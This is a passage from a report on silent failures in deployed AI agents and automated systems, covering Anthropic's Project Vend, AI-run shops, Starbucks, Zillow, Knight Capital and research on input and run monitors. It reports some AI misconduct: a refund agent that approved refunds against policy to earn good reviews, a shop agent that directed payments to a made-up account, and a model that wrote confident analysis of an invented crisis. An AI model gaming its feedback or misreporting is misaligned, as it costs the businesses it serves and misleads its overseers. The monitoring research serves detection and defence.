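In 2025, Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic moved the vending experiment into the real world. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic, the agent chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

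The agent did some of the job well. It quickly found suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk when a customer asked for it, and reordered products when they ran low. It lost money mainly on pricing. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted them too, and the agent quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought many cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave away products and discount codes to people who asked for them, and passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15.

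Customers told the agent about several of its mistakes, with little effect. One pointed out that it was charging $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get the same drink free, but the agent kept selling it at that price. Another asked why it gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount when nearly all of its customers worked at Anthropic. The agent agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. An agent that keeps no lasting record of a correction can repeat the error even after someone points it out.

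For a time, the agent told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. This mistake was fully silent, since nothing in the agent's own messages would have warned anyone. Comparing sales with money received would have shown a shortfall, but Anthropic doesn't say who found the problem or how much money was involved.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that by December, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared, and the business had expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London. The agent now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Its inventory system always displayed what it had paid for each item, and it could check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It also had to follow a procedure of checking the price and delivery time before answering a new request, which Anthropic counts among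 the changes that helped most. Prices rose and promised delivery times lengthened, but both were more realistic.

Nobody can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic made them during the same months and without a control group. The employees had also begun to tire of haggling with the agent, which would have raised profits even without the changes.

A supervising agent was less successful. Anthropic added a "chief executive" called Seymour Cash, based on the same model as the shopkeeper, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the supervisor approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic concludes that the supervisor shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots.

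In one case, an employee proposed a contract that would fix the price of a large quantity of onions for January. Both agents were ready to go ahead, and neither expressed any doubt about the unusual request. The supervisor cancelled the plan only after another employee told the agents that an obscure 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, forbids such contracts.

A trial at the Wall Street Journal went much worse. Reporters tested a similar pair of agents with 1,000 dollars to spend, and according to Futurism, the agents bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. The reporters were trying to trick the agents, so the result is better evidence about manipulation than about mistakes agents make without being tricked.

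### A shop and a café open to the public

Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an agent called Luna in charge. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that the agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, designed the interior and hired two people. It also forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. The error was easy to notice, since a shop can't open without staff, and the agent quickly contacted its new employees and found one who could come in at short notice.

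The agent's purchasing error was less noticeable. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) lists repeated over-ordering of candles among the shop's problems, along with missing price tags and a false claim to callers that the agent had ordered tea, which the shop doesn't sell. *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, from the news aggregator gentic.news, says Bloomberg also reported the surplus of candles. Of the errors in these trials, this is the most similar to the surplus cans, because the agent ordered more candles when it already had too many. Neither account gives the number of candles, their cost or the reason for the repeated orders.

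The agent also lost track of its own decisions. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the agent dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts only after someone reminded it of the lateness policy it had written. A purchasing agent could forget a limit on orders in the same way, so a company should enforce such limits in software that the agent can't change.

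Reports on how these businesses are doing differ widely. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September article by the local news site SFGATE, whose reporter found no customers and a shop that was losing money fast. This is weak evidence about the agent's ordering, because the rent is 7,500 dollars a month (90,000 a year), according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), and SFist notes that the founders never expected the shop to be lucrative. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a much better review of a café in Stockholm, where Andon Labs put another agent in charge. It assessed the café after two weeks, which is long enough to show that customers are coming but not whether the agent is buying stock that won't sell.

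### How long an error could stay hidden

People found many of these errors because they were closely involved in the businesses. In Project Vend, the customers worked in the same building as the researchers and could complain to the agent at any time. The agent also could not pay for goods itself, so a person saw every purchase before it went through. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at the company's seven office machines, where staff could help with orders and restocking when an agent asked. Observer quotes the founders as saying they were "monitoring every interaction" at the San Francisco shop.

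A large company spreads these roles across many people. The employee who sees a full warehouse may not know that an agent placed the orders, and the manager responsible for the agent may never visit the warehouse. The trials can't show how long those two people would take to share what they know.

Errors are also easier to see because the businesses are small. The simulated vending machine has only twelve slots. When Claude 3.5 Haiku demanded a refund for goods it wrongly thought were missing, the order was worth $272.50, more than half of its starting cash. By contrast, the invented can plant, which loses $6,000 a day, might belong to a company with thousands of other products and enough credit to pay for the surplus for months.

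Even in a tiny business, how soon an owner notices a failure depends on what the owner monitors. An agent in the original Vending-Bench that bought and sold nothing could pay the daily fee from its 500 dollars for 250 days. An owner who waited for the money to run out would not discover the problem until then, while one who checked daily sales would see it within about the first week.

Andon Labs and Anthropic could answer part of the question from records they probably already have. For each costly mistake, they could publish the date of the agent's first wrong action, the date someone first mentioned it, and whether that person was a customer, an employee or a researcher reading the logs. So far they have described the mistakes, often in detail, but not how long it took anyone to mention them.

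## Deployed systems: surveys, an incident log and company cases

Andon Labs and Anthropic set out to publish their agents' mistakes. Most companies have no reason to publish theirs, so outsiders usually learn about a failure only when managers answer a survey or a loss becomes too large to keep private.

### What surveys can count

The consulting firm McKinsey's annual AI survey of companies found that 62% of respondents worked for organisations that were at least experimenting with AI agents (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025, *The state of AI in 2025*). According to IDM's *McKinsey*, a trade-press summary of the survey, 23% were already scaling them beyond pilots.

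Large companies account for most of the growth since then. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. Among organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling agents in at least one department, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at about 22%.

Few of these agents work in factories. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* (2026) gives shares by department ranging from 12% of respondents in IT to 3% in manufacturing. McKinsey counts a system as an agent only if it uses a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as a language model) and can plan and carry out several steps. An image classifier connected to a production scheduler would not qualify, so the beverage maker might truthfully have answered that it used no agents.

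The surveys' figures on failures are harder to interpret. According to IDM, 51% of respondents in 2025 reported at least one negative consequence from AI, and 30% reported inaccuracy. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations from December 2025 to January 2026, and only about 8% reported an AI-related incident.

The two surveys put different questions to different groups, so the sixfold drop in half a year is unlikely to mean that AI became six times safer. A "negative consequence" could be a wrong figure in a draft that someone corrected the same afternoon, while an "incident" suggests something serious enough for the organisation to record. The 8% figure comes from people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, who may not hear about errors such as an excess order in a warehouse.

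Neither survey can count a failure that nobody has found. If $F$ is the share of organisations that had a failure, and $D$ is the chance that someone found it and told the respondent before the survey, then

$$\text{reported share} = F \times D$$

A reported share of 8% could mean that 8% of organisations had a failure and all of them found it, or that 40% had one and a fifth of them found it. Surveying more organisations would measure the reported share more precisely but would not separate the failure rate from the detection rate.

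Better monitoring can make a company look worse. IT Brief UK quotes Alexander Sukharevsky, a senior partner at McKinsey, as saying that the companies that gain most from AI report more negative consequences than their peers. He attributes this to their using AI in critical work that needs sensitive monitoring. His explanation combines two causes. Critical work gives AI more chances to do harm, and sensitive monitoring detects more of that harm.

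McKinsey's 8% is about the same as the year before, although large companies now use more agents. Agents may have become safer, companies may be missing more of the agents' mistakes, or the added agents may be doing low-risk work. McKinsey also reports that almost 60% of the organisations with incidents rated their own response as "satisfactory or negative". That is about 24 organisations, and the figure doesn't show how many of them gave a negative rating.

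The risk also depends on how much agents do before a person gets involved. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined a survey of practitioners with interviews, found that 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, which suggests that many companies limit how much their agents do unsupervised.

Capping the number of steps limits the damage from one run but does little against an error that recurs in every run. A replenishment agent might need only four steps to read the stock, calculate the gap, create an order and send it, and it could repeat the same mistake every morning. The study kept its interviewees anonymous and reported their answers only in aggregate, so nobody can check whether agents with shorter runs failed less often or had their failures found sooner.

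### An eight-week log of silent failures

A log kept by a system's operators can include details that surveys leave out, such as how long silent failures lasted and how people found them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), an independent researcher's account of a personal-assistant system, gives both. The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting news and summarising notes, and sends the results to its owner through WhatsApp and Discord. It doesn't buy anything, so the log contains no stock or financial losses.

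Wu recorded 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. Wu included an incident only if it had reached the live system, if every automatic indicator had shown normal operation for a period while something was wrong, and if there was a completed investigation with a timeline and a diagram of causes.

Each investigation looked for a trigger, an amplifier that spread the error and a concealer that hid it. In one incident, the trigger was a malformed character in text the system had collected from the web. It caused a request to fail, and a script wrote the error messages into the same channel as the data. A language model then treated the messages as news and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. The owner received the analysis in a routine digest.

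Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The live computer behaves differently from the test computer | 1, plus 6 lesser events | A monitoring script crashed on an invalid character and stayed off for 7 days |
| The code rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
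| The error message disappears or loses its meaning | 5 | A used-up quota reached the owner as "Bad Gateway" two days running |
| A model or program turns the error into plausible output | 4 | The invented Hugging Face crisis |
| Someone omits a step, or a diagnostic tool is itself blocked | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

One incident in the second class resembles a supplier changing its file format. A program read a language model's answers by position, expecting the title and each other field on a fixed line. The model sometimes left out a line, which moved every later field up by one. The program raised no error, and users received messages with a stray separator where the title should have been.

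According to Wu, the silent failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The longest involved a backup to an external disk, which failed because the operating system denied the backup job access. The diagnostic tools were also denied access and returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. But Wu also calls this a 60-day investigation and describes weeks of testing six wrong explanations, so someone had noticed the failure well before the 60 days were over.

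Another failure may have stayed hidden for longer. Of the system's 827 automatic checks, 67 contained no working code because the program looked for the code in the wrong field. They passed every time "for months", in a system that was only about three months old. Wu found them after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which still passed.

People noticed about 70% of the silent failures by reading the system's output and seeing something odd, such as a digest that seemed shallow or an analysis that had not arrived. Wu describes this share as qualitative, so it is better read as "most" than as a measurement. Wu then set aside half an hour a week to read the output without programming, and this continued to find more than the automatic checks did.

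The 4,286 software tests found almost none of the incidents, partly because a problem caught by a test would never have become a silent incident and entered the log. The same applies to the daily audit, which ran the 827 checks. Wu examined whether the audit, as it stood before each of the first 15 incidents, could have caught that incident. It could have given a partial warning in 2 cases and a full warning in none. In 12 of the 15, the audit had no check of the relevant kind.

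After each incident, Wu added checks. In 13 of the 15 cases (87%), Wu judged that these would block at least half of future failures of the same class, but did not observe them doing so in all 13. Wu also deliberately reproduced 10 known incidents and tested 6 suspected weaknesses, which provides somewhat firmer support. The checks caught all 16, but only after Wu had added more checks following an earlier attempt.

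Narrow repairs did not keep the same fault from appearing elsewhere. Wu fixed a missing line of code in one script, but two days later an automated tool introduced the same omission into eight others. Adding pictures of the festive can to the beverage maker's training data would likewise help with that label, but the spring design could cause the same failure.

The log also shows why a count of known failures is too low. The number of failures hidden at any moment depends on how often they begin and how long they last:

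$$\text{hidden failures} = \text{new failures per day} \times \text{average days until someone notices}$$

Wu's log records 22 incidents in 55 days, or 0.4 a day. If incidents took an average of five days to notice, about two would be hidden at any time, or twelve if the average were thirty days. The true rate could be higher than 0.4 a day, since the log leaves out any failure that was still hidden when Wu finished it.

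These findings all come from a single system. Wu built and owns it, and classified the incidents with the help of Claude, which also drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. No independent reviewer repeated the classification. Reading the output may also be a less effective check in a business. Wu knew the system well enough to recognise a strange digest at a glance, but an order for 60,000 cans looks much the same whether or not customers want them.

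### Starbucks: changing packaging and a miscounting app

The Starbucks counting tool is the closest well-documented parallel to the beverage-can case. In September 2025, the company introduced Automated Counting in about 11,300 company-operated stores in North America. Waylon Cunningham of Reuters reported that staff held a tablet up to shelves of milk, syrup and other drinks supplies, and the app counted the items using a camera and laser measurements. GeekWire's *Starbucks scrapped an AI inventory tool and left a Seattle-area startup blindsided* reports that the tool was meant to cut an hour's work to 10 to 12 minutes.

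NomadGo, which supplied Starbucks' AI counting app, claimed it was 99% accurate. The Next Web's *Starbucks’ AI tool didn’t die in a pilot*, which summarises an investigation by the business magazine Fast Company, says the figure came from controlled tests. In stores, the app confused types of milk, swapped syrups and once counted a bin as food. Near Seattle, it counted five cartons of oat milk as ten because the camera picked up a reflection in a steel fridge.

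Fast Company's investigation also links the app's problems to new packaging. David Greschler, NomadGo's chief executive, said that seasonal cups and limited-time packaging could need up to six weeks of retraining, and that his developers sometimes learned about new items only when the items were already on the shelves. If a holiday design stays in stores for eight weeks and retraining starts on the day it arrives, the app could be unreliable for six of them. The same lack of communication between a company and its system's developers may have caused the can case.

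Greschler has an interest in this explanation because it makes Starbucks partly responsible for the errors. GeekWire's account comes from the same investigation, so it does not independently confirm the explanation. Seasonal packaging was a known weakness of the app, but neither account includes the number of miscounts that involved new packaging. Reflections, patchy Wi-Fi and similar-looking milk cartons also caused trouble with products that had not changed.

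Carl Addison, a shift supervisor, told Fortune that the app "started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time". Dataset shift would produce a decline like that as products changed after training, but one employee's impression isn't enough to establish that this happened.

The wrong counts may have affected deliveries. At the launch, Starbucks planned to automate restocking orders "soon", according to Foodservice Equipment Reports' *Starbucks Adds AI-Powered Automated Counting*, but the available accounts do not show whether it did. In *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*, Rogelberg (2026) reports Addison's view that when the app overcounted a product, the store received too little of it, as would be expected if a replenishment rule used the counts. Rogelberg adds that undercounts also left stores short, which is puzzling because an undercount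 should lead to too much being delivered.

Starbucks' technology chief said at the launch that stores were counting stock eight times as often as before. More frequent counting would not have corrected the error if a camera misread the same carton in the same way each time. An independent count would have revealed the error, but not every store could rely on one. In Graham, Texas, a weak Wi-Fi connection wiped a manager's count partway through, and her superiors had ruled out counting by hand.

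Staff noticed the errors almost immediately, according to GeekWire. Engadget points out that even in the promotional video, the app missed a bottle of peppermint syrup while counting the bottles beside it. Cunningham made the complaints public on 27 January 2026 in *Inside Starbucks' supply struggles*. Starbucks replied that the app had improved product availability, but it did not say by how much, according to Aaj News' *Starbucks struggles to fix chronic supply shortages in US stores*.

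Starbucks told NomadGo on 3 April that it was ending the programme, and told its staff on 18 May. In May, the company said it wanted to standardise how stores count stock. According to Restaurant Technology News' *Why Starbucks Was Right to Pull the Plug on Its AI Inventory* (2026), Starbucks did not confirm the errors as the reason. The company later told GeekWire, however, that the tool "fell short".

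Nobody has published what the miscounts cost. Insiders estimated that the programme may have cost more than 10 million dollars over several years, but Starbucks would have spent that even if every count had been right.

People were more involved in this case than in the can case. An employee did each scan in front of the shelf and could see when the count was wrong, so the failure was not silent for the staff, even though the app gave no warning. Without evidence that the app placed orders by itself, it is also better described as a counting tool than as an agent.

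### Zillow Offers: a price forecast applied to thousands of homes

Zillow, an American property website, lost far more money on a forecast. Its Zillow Offers business bought homes, repaired them and resold them. The company had to make each offer months before it knew what the home would sell for, so the offer depended on a prediction.

In November 2021, Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business. In its third-quarter results, it wrote down its stock of homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had agreed to buy but did not yet own. Cisco's losses in 2001 likewise included goods it had committed to buy but had not received.

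Zillow's price forecasts were part of the problem. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. American house prices rose unusually fast in the first half of 2021, then more slowly. The relationship between a home's features and its selling price a few months later had changed, which is concept shift. A detector that looked only for unusual homes would probably have missed it, because the homes themselves had not changed.

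Managers decided how much money would depend on that forecast. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter, up from 3,805 in the second, and sold 3,032, so its inventory grew by more than 6,600 homes. If it had bought a tenth as many homes with the same average error, the write-down would have been about a tenth as large.

In October, Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog in renovations and closings. The backlog also affected the risk, because a home that waits longer for repairs reaches the market later, and the company has to predict its price further ahead.

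The filings contain no breakdown of the loss between the forecast and these decisions. Any division would be somewhat arbitrary, because the loss depended on the error per home multiplied by the number of homes. The model determined only part of the error per home, because managers also chose how much margin to leave between the predicted selling price and the offer.

People ran Zillow Offers using pricing software, and the company's filings do not describe an AI agent buying homes on its own. The error was silent at first because a forecast that is too high looks the same as an accurate one until the home sells. Zillow did not disclose in its filings when employees first noticed that forecasts were too high. For homes bought at the start of the third quarter, the public announcement came about four months after purchase.

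### Knight Capital: a familiar flag with an old meaning

Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lost more than 460 million dollars in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, described the failure in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The trading software followed fixed rules and contained no AI agent, but it failed in much the same way as a replenishment system that keeps ordering because it can't detect what has arrived.

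Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange would start that day. To activate the code, Knight's developers reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. A technician installed the new code on seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

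When orders carrying the flag arrived that morning, seven servers handled them correctly. The company had changed the flag's meaning, but the eighth server still used the old one and started Power Peg. The flag was a valid input, so a check for unfamiliar data would have found nothing wrong.

Power Peg should have stopped sending orders once a customer's order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted completed shares to another part of the system and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. Power Peg no longer received the count, so it kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

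An internal system began e-mailing a group of Knight employees about the error at about 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened. It sent 97 messages describing the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Knight's attempt to stop the losses made them worse. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so the flag triggered the old function on those servers too. The company was losing an average of about 10 million dollars a minute and had very little time to find the cause. A way to stop all trading at once would have limited the loss even before anyone understood the fault.

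Knight's case fits Wu's broader definition of silent failure, which covers any error signal that fails to reach a person in a form they can act on, because the e-mails reached people's inboxes but no one acted on them. It was not a silent failure in the strict sense, since the system did send those e-mails.

### A refund agent with the wrong feedback

In the CNBC article, IBM described a customer-service agent that approved refunds against policy because they brought good reviews. It is the only system among these company cases that published accounts describe as an AI agent acting on its own. Todd writes in *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* that the pattern began when one customer received such a refund and then left a positive review.

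The feedback was at fault because the company measured success by review scores, and customers would give good reviews in return for money. Scores would therefore have improved as the losses grew. A detector for unfamiliar input would not have helped, since the requests were familiar.

Todd says the behaviour continued for weeks before anyone caught it, but the blog post is a second-hand account. Todd also attributes Noe Ramos's phrase "silent failure at scale" to IBM. Neither Todd nor Virtuwise, which also summarises the CNBC article, names the company or says how much it lost.

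### From the first sign to the stop

The failures at the three named companies differ in speed and size, but in each case an automated result affected many transactions before the company stopped it.

| | Starbucks | Zillow Offers | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed input | New packaging; store conditions unlike the tests | Home prices that no longer followed the forecast | A reused flag that one server handled in the old way |
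| Automated action | Counted stock, which may have affected deliveries | Predicted prices used for offers | Sent share orders |
| First sign | Staff saw wrong counts | Not published; sales below the forecast would show it | E-mails before the market opened |
| Detection delay | Almost none for staff | Not published; up to about four months from purchase to announcement | None for the e-mail system; staff missed the messages |
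| Loss | Not published | About $304 million written down in one quarter, with more expected | More than $460 million |
| AI agent | No evidence of one | No evidence of one | No |
| Silent | In the app, but not to staff | At first | No |

None of the three combines an AI agent, unfamiliar input and complete silence. The can case may combine all of them, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

At Starbucks and Knight, the first sign of failure came well before the failure ended. Starbucks' staff saw miscounts soon after the September launch, but the company kept using the app until the following May, including for six weeks after it had told NomadGo it would stop. Baristas could correct counts in their own stores but could not withdraw the app from all 11,300. Knight's e-mails arrived before it had lost any money. A more sensitive detector would have changed little at either company unless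 its warning had reached someone who could stop the system.

Zillow got its best evidence about its forecasts only when homes sold. It could have limited its losses by buying more slowly until enough homes had sold.

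## Tests of monitors that watch the agent and its inputs

An agent that misreads its input usually sends no message, whereas Knight Capital's system sent its staff 97 e-mails before the market opened. A company can add a monitor, a separate program that raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Input monitors compare the data reaching the agent with data from a period when it worked well. Run monitors examine the agent's steps, the results its tools return, or the internal states of its model. Most of these monitors work without access to the right answer, which makes them cheap enough to run all day but limits what they can find.

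### Comparing new input with old

One kind of input monitor gives every item a distance score. For pictures of cans, a program first reduces each picture to a list of numbers, called features, which often come from the inner layers of the classifier itself. Over a reference set of familiar pictures, it calculates the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much the features vary, separately and together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new picture with features $x$ is then

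$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (x-\mu)}$$

With a single feature, this score is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If familiar cans have an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, a can with a brightness of 120 scores 4. The company sets a threshold that few familiar cans exceed, and the monitor flags any can that scores above it. Other monitors use the classifier's uncertainty as the score.

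Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither score measures unfamiliarity. A badly dented can may be far from the average even though the training pictures included dents, and a blurred picture of an ordinary can may leave the classifier unsure. A snowman label could also score as normal if the classifier learned to ignore artwork because it didn't help separate sound cans from faulty ones. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more training data did not solve the problem.

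A batch of items gives more evidence than a single one, because it also shows how often each kind of item occurs. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of testing whether a new batch comes from the same distribution as a reference sample. Their best method takes the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each class and compares them across the two samples, one class at a time. The comparison is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

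$$Z = \max_z \big|F_{\text{reference}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\big|$$

Here $F(z)$ is the share of items whose value is at most $z$. Testing more classes raises the chance of a false alarm, so the method divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of classes.

Suppose the camera in the can plant normally assigns a fault probability above one half to 2% of cans, but to 62% on the first festive day. The gap is then at least 0.60. With 1,000 reference cans and 100 new ones, a gap of about 0.14 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the test would raise an alarm within the first hundred cans. A similar test could work at the scheduler, which receives familiar fault codes in unfamiliar numbers. The alarm wouldn't show whether the camera or the cans were at fault, since a batch of misprinted labels would have the same effect.

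Rabanser and colleagues tested their method on standard sets of small images that they had altered, for example by adding noise or rotating them. The table shows how often the method detected the change, averaged over alterations from faint to severe.

| Share of images altered | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 14% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
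| 100% | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Batch tests suit cameras and sensors much better than the documents that many purchasing agents read. A plant that ships 40,000 cans a day can collect 1,000 pictures in well under an hour, while an agent that reads one price file a week from each supplier would need 19 years to collect 1,000 files from one supplier.

### Harmless changes and invisible errors

An input test detects change, but the change may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues used photographs of objects on a turntable, with one half of the rotation as the reference and the other half as the new data. Their test correctly detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The test even raised an alarm on the original version of a well-known collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly more to the right than those in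 the test set.

They suggest having a person label the new items that differ most from the reference, then checking the classifier's answers against those labels. In their experiments, this required labeling only 0.1% to 1% of the items. In the can plant, a supervisor could look at twenty of the most unusual cans and see within a minute that they were holiday designs.

Newer methods are designed to detect harm without a person's help. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called D3M, which creates many slightly different versions of the classifier's last layer. For a batch of new inputs, it finds the version whose predictions differ most often from the main classifier's. It raises an alarm if the rate of differing predictions is higher than in nearly all familiar batches of the same size.

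The table shows how often several monitors raised an alarm when given 50 inputs from a new source on which the classifier was known to do worse. The new sources were patients at other hospitals, a new set of everyday photographs, and tissue slides prepared elsewhere. The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 10%.

| Monitor | Heart patients | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test on the classifier's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
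| Mahalanobis distance, adjusted version | 66% | 4% | 89% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On the photographs, the distance monitor raised alarms less often than the 10% rate it was allowed on familiar data, so it was useless there. The disagreement methods did much better. Detectron needs the original training data and further training while in use. D3M avoids both, but its results varied widely between repeated runs. Its detection rate on heart patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

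Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 14 days. They trained it on records from before 2018 and applied it to later ones. The data changed but the model's accuracy barely did, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older ones, its accuracy fell, and D3M and the other monitors detected the change. *Suitability Filter* (2025) reports that its method gave the right verdict in all of the roughly 8,400 experiments on the FMoW-WILDS benchmark where accuracy had dropped by more than 3 percentage points.

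These methods succeed when errors leave a trace in the inputs or outputs, but some errors leave none. A doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), calls measuring a loss of accuracy without labels impossible unless one makes further assumptions. For example, if the scheduler's fault code arrives a hundred times a day both before and after its meaning changes, a monitor that receives only the codes gets identical data in both periods and must give the same result for both.

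Detecting a change in how inputs relate to outcomes requires knowing some of the true outcomes. *WATCH* (2025) describes running two monitors in parallel, one that watches only the inputs and one that also detects this kind of change. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is an extreme change in the inputs. If only the second does, the inputs look normal but their relationship to outcomes has changed.

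*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines an alarm in terms of errors instead of change. If $R_0$ is the error rate under normal conditions and $\epsilon$ is the increase that the company will tolerate, the monitor looks for evidence that the running error rate $\bar{R}_t$ has at some point exceeded their sum:

$$\bar{R}_t > R_0 + \epsilon$$

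A plant that normally misreads 1% of its cans and can tolerate another 2 percentage points would get an alarm once the evidence showed a rate above 3%. The method also limits false alarms over the whole period of monitoring, whereas a test repeated daily with a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 18 false alarms a year.

### Learning what a normal run looks like

A run monitor can detect problems that begin after the input arrives, such as an agent calling the wrong tool. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) recorded thousands of runs by two multi-agent systems, one for stock market analysis and the other for research and writing. They reduced each run to 16 features, such as its length, its duration and the number of tools it used. A detector trained on labelled runs correctly classified 98% of the first system's runs and 95%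 of the second's. A detector trained only on normal runs correctly classified 96% and 90%.

These scores are less impressive than they look. In the paper's data, 62% of the stock-market runs and 64% of the writing runs were labelled abnormal, so calling every run abnormal would have scored 62% and 64%. The labels include loud failures, because any run with a recorded error counted as abnormal. Any run that used the same tool twice also counted as abnormal, although a purchasing agent might have a good reason to look up stock in two warehouses. The number of tool calls was among the most informative features, which suggests that the detectors partly learned the labelling rule.

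On the stock-market system, the better detector missed 13 of 438 abnormal runs, and the other missed the same 13 and three more. Many of the missed runs were short and took a wrong path without an error or a repeated call. Pathak and colleagues describe them as strong examples of silent failure. The detectors were therefore weakest on the runs that a company most needs help detecting.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, also trained monitors only on healthy runs, but had them raise alarms while a run was still going on. The study covers 2,823 runs, mostly by small open models. The main monitor predicts what the next step should look like, including its text, the tool it uses and the model's token probabilities. It then measures the surprise $z_t$, the prediction error compared with healthy runs, and adds it up with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum):

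$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - \kappa)$$

The constant $\kappa$ allows for ordinary variation. If $\kappa$ is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 3, a single step with a surprise of 4 sets off the alarm. Steps with a surprise of 0.8 add only 0.3 each, so the alarm comes at the eleventh such step, and a run that ends before then gets no alarm. Dubey's results also depend on how many steps followed the fault. With at most three, the main monitor detected 9 percentage points more failures than a simple distance score, and with nine or more, it detected 40 points more.

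Dubey deliberately introduced faults into most of the failing runs. Across nine collections of real runs, the monitor detected between 48% and 100% of loops, where an agent repeats the same action. It did badly when a tool returned the wrong content, detecting 0% to 20% of wrong documents and 5% to 50% of garbled data. Adding features that compare each result with the agent's request raised detection of such faults across the runs from 28% to 59%.

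This kind of monitor also has to learn what is normal for each agent separately. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on one model and applied it to another doing the same tasks, it told failed runs from healthy ones no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.53) and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.89. A company that replaces the model behind its agent would therefore have to collect a new set of healthy runs before it could trust the alarms.

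The monitors were much less useful for failures that nobody had deliberately introduced. Dubey ran 30 tasks with a setting that made the model's output more random, and 11 of them failed. The agent stopped without finishing in seven, invented a count in three, and mixed up its sources in one. The monitors caught one of the three invented counts, and across all 11 failures their scores distinguished failed runs from healthy ones no better than chance. Eleven failures are too few for a firm estimate, but they are a reason not to rely on results from artificial faults. A five-line program that checked whether the last step contained an answer caught all seven unfinished runs.

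### Checking what the tools return

Simple rules also worked well on tool results. One of Dubey's checks tests whether each result has a form the tool can return. For example, if a stock tool always returns a product code and a whole number, an error page would fail the check. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs with deliberately corrupted content, nearly always within one step. It also flagged 44% of loops but none of the other kinds of fault.

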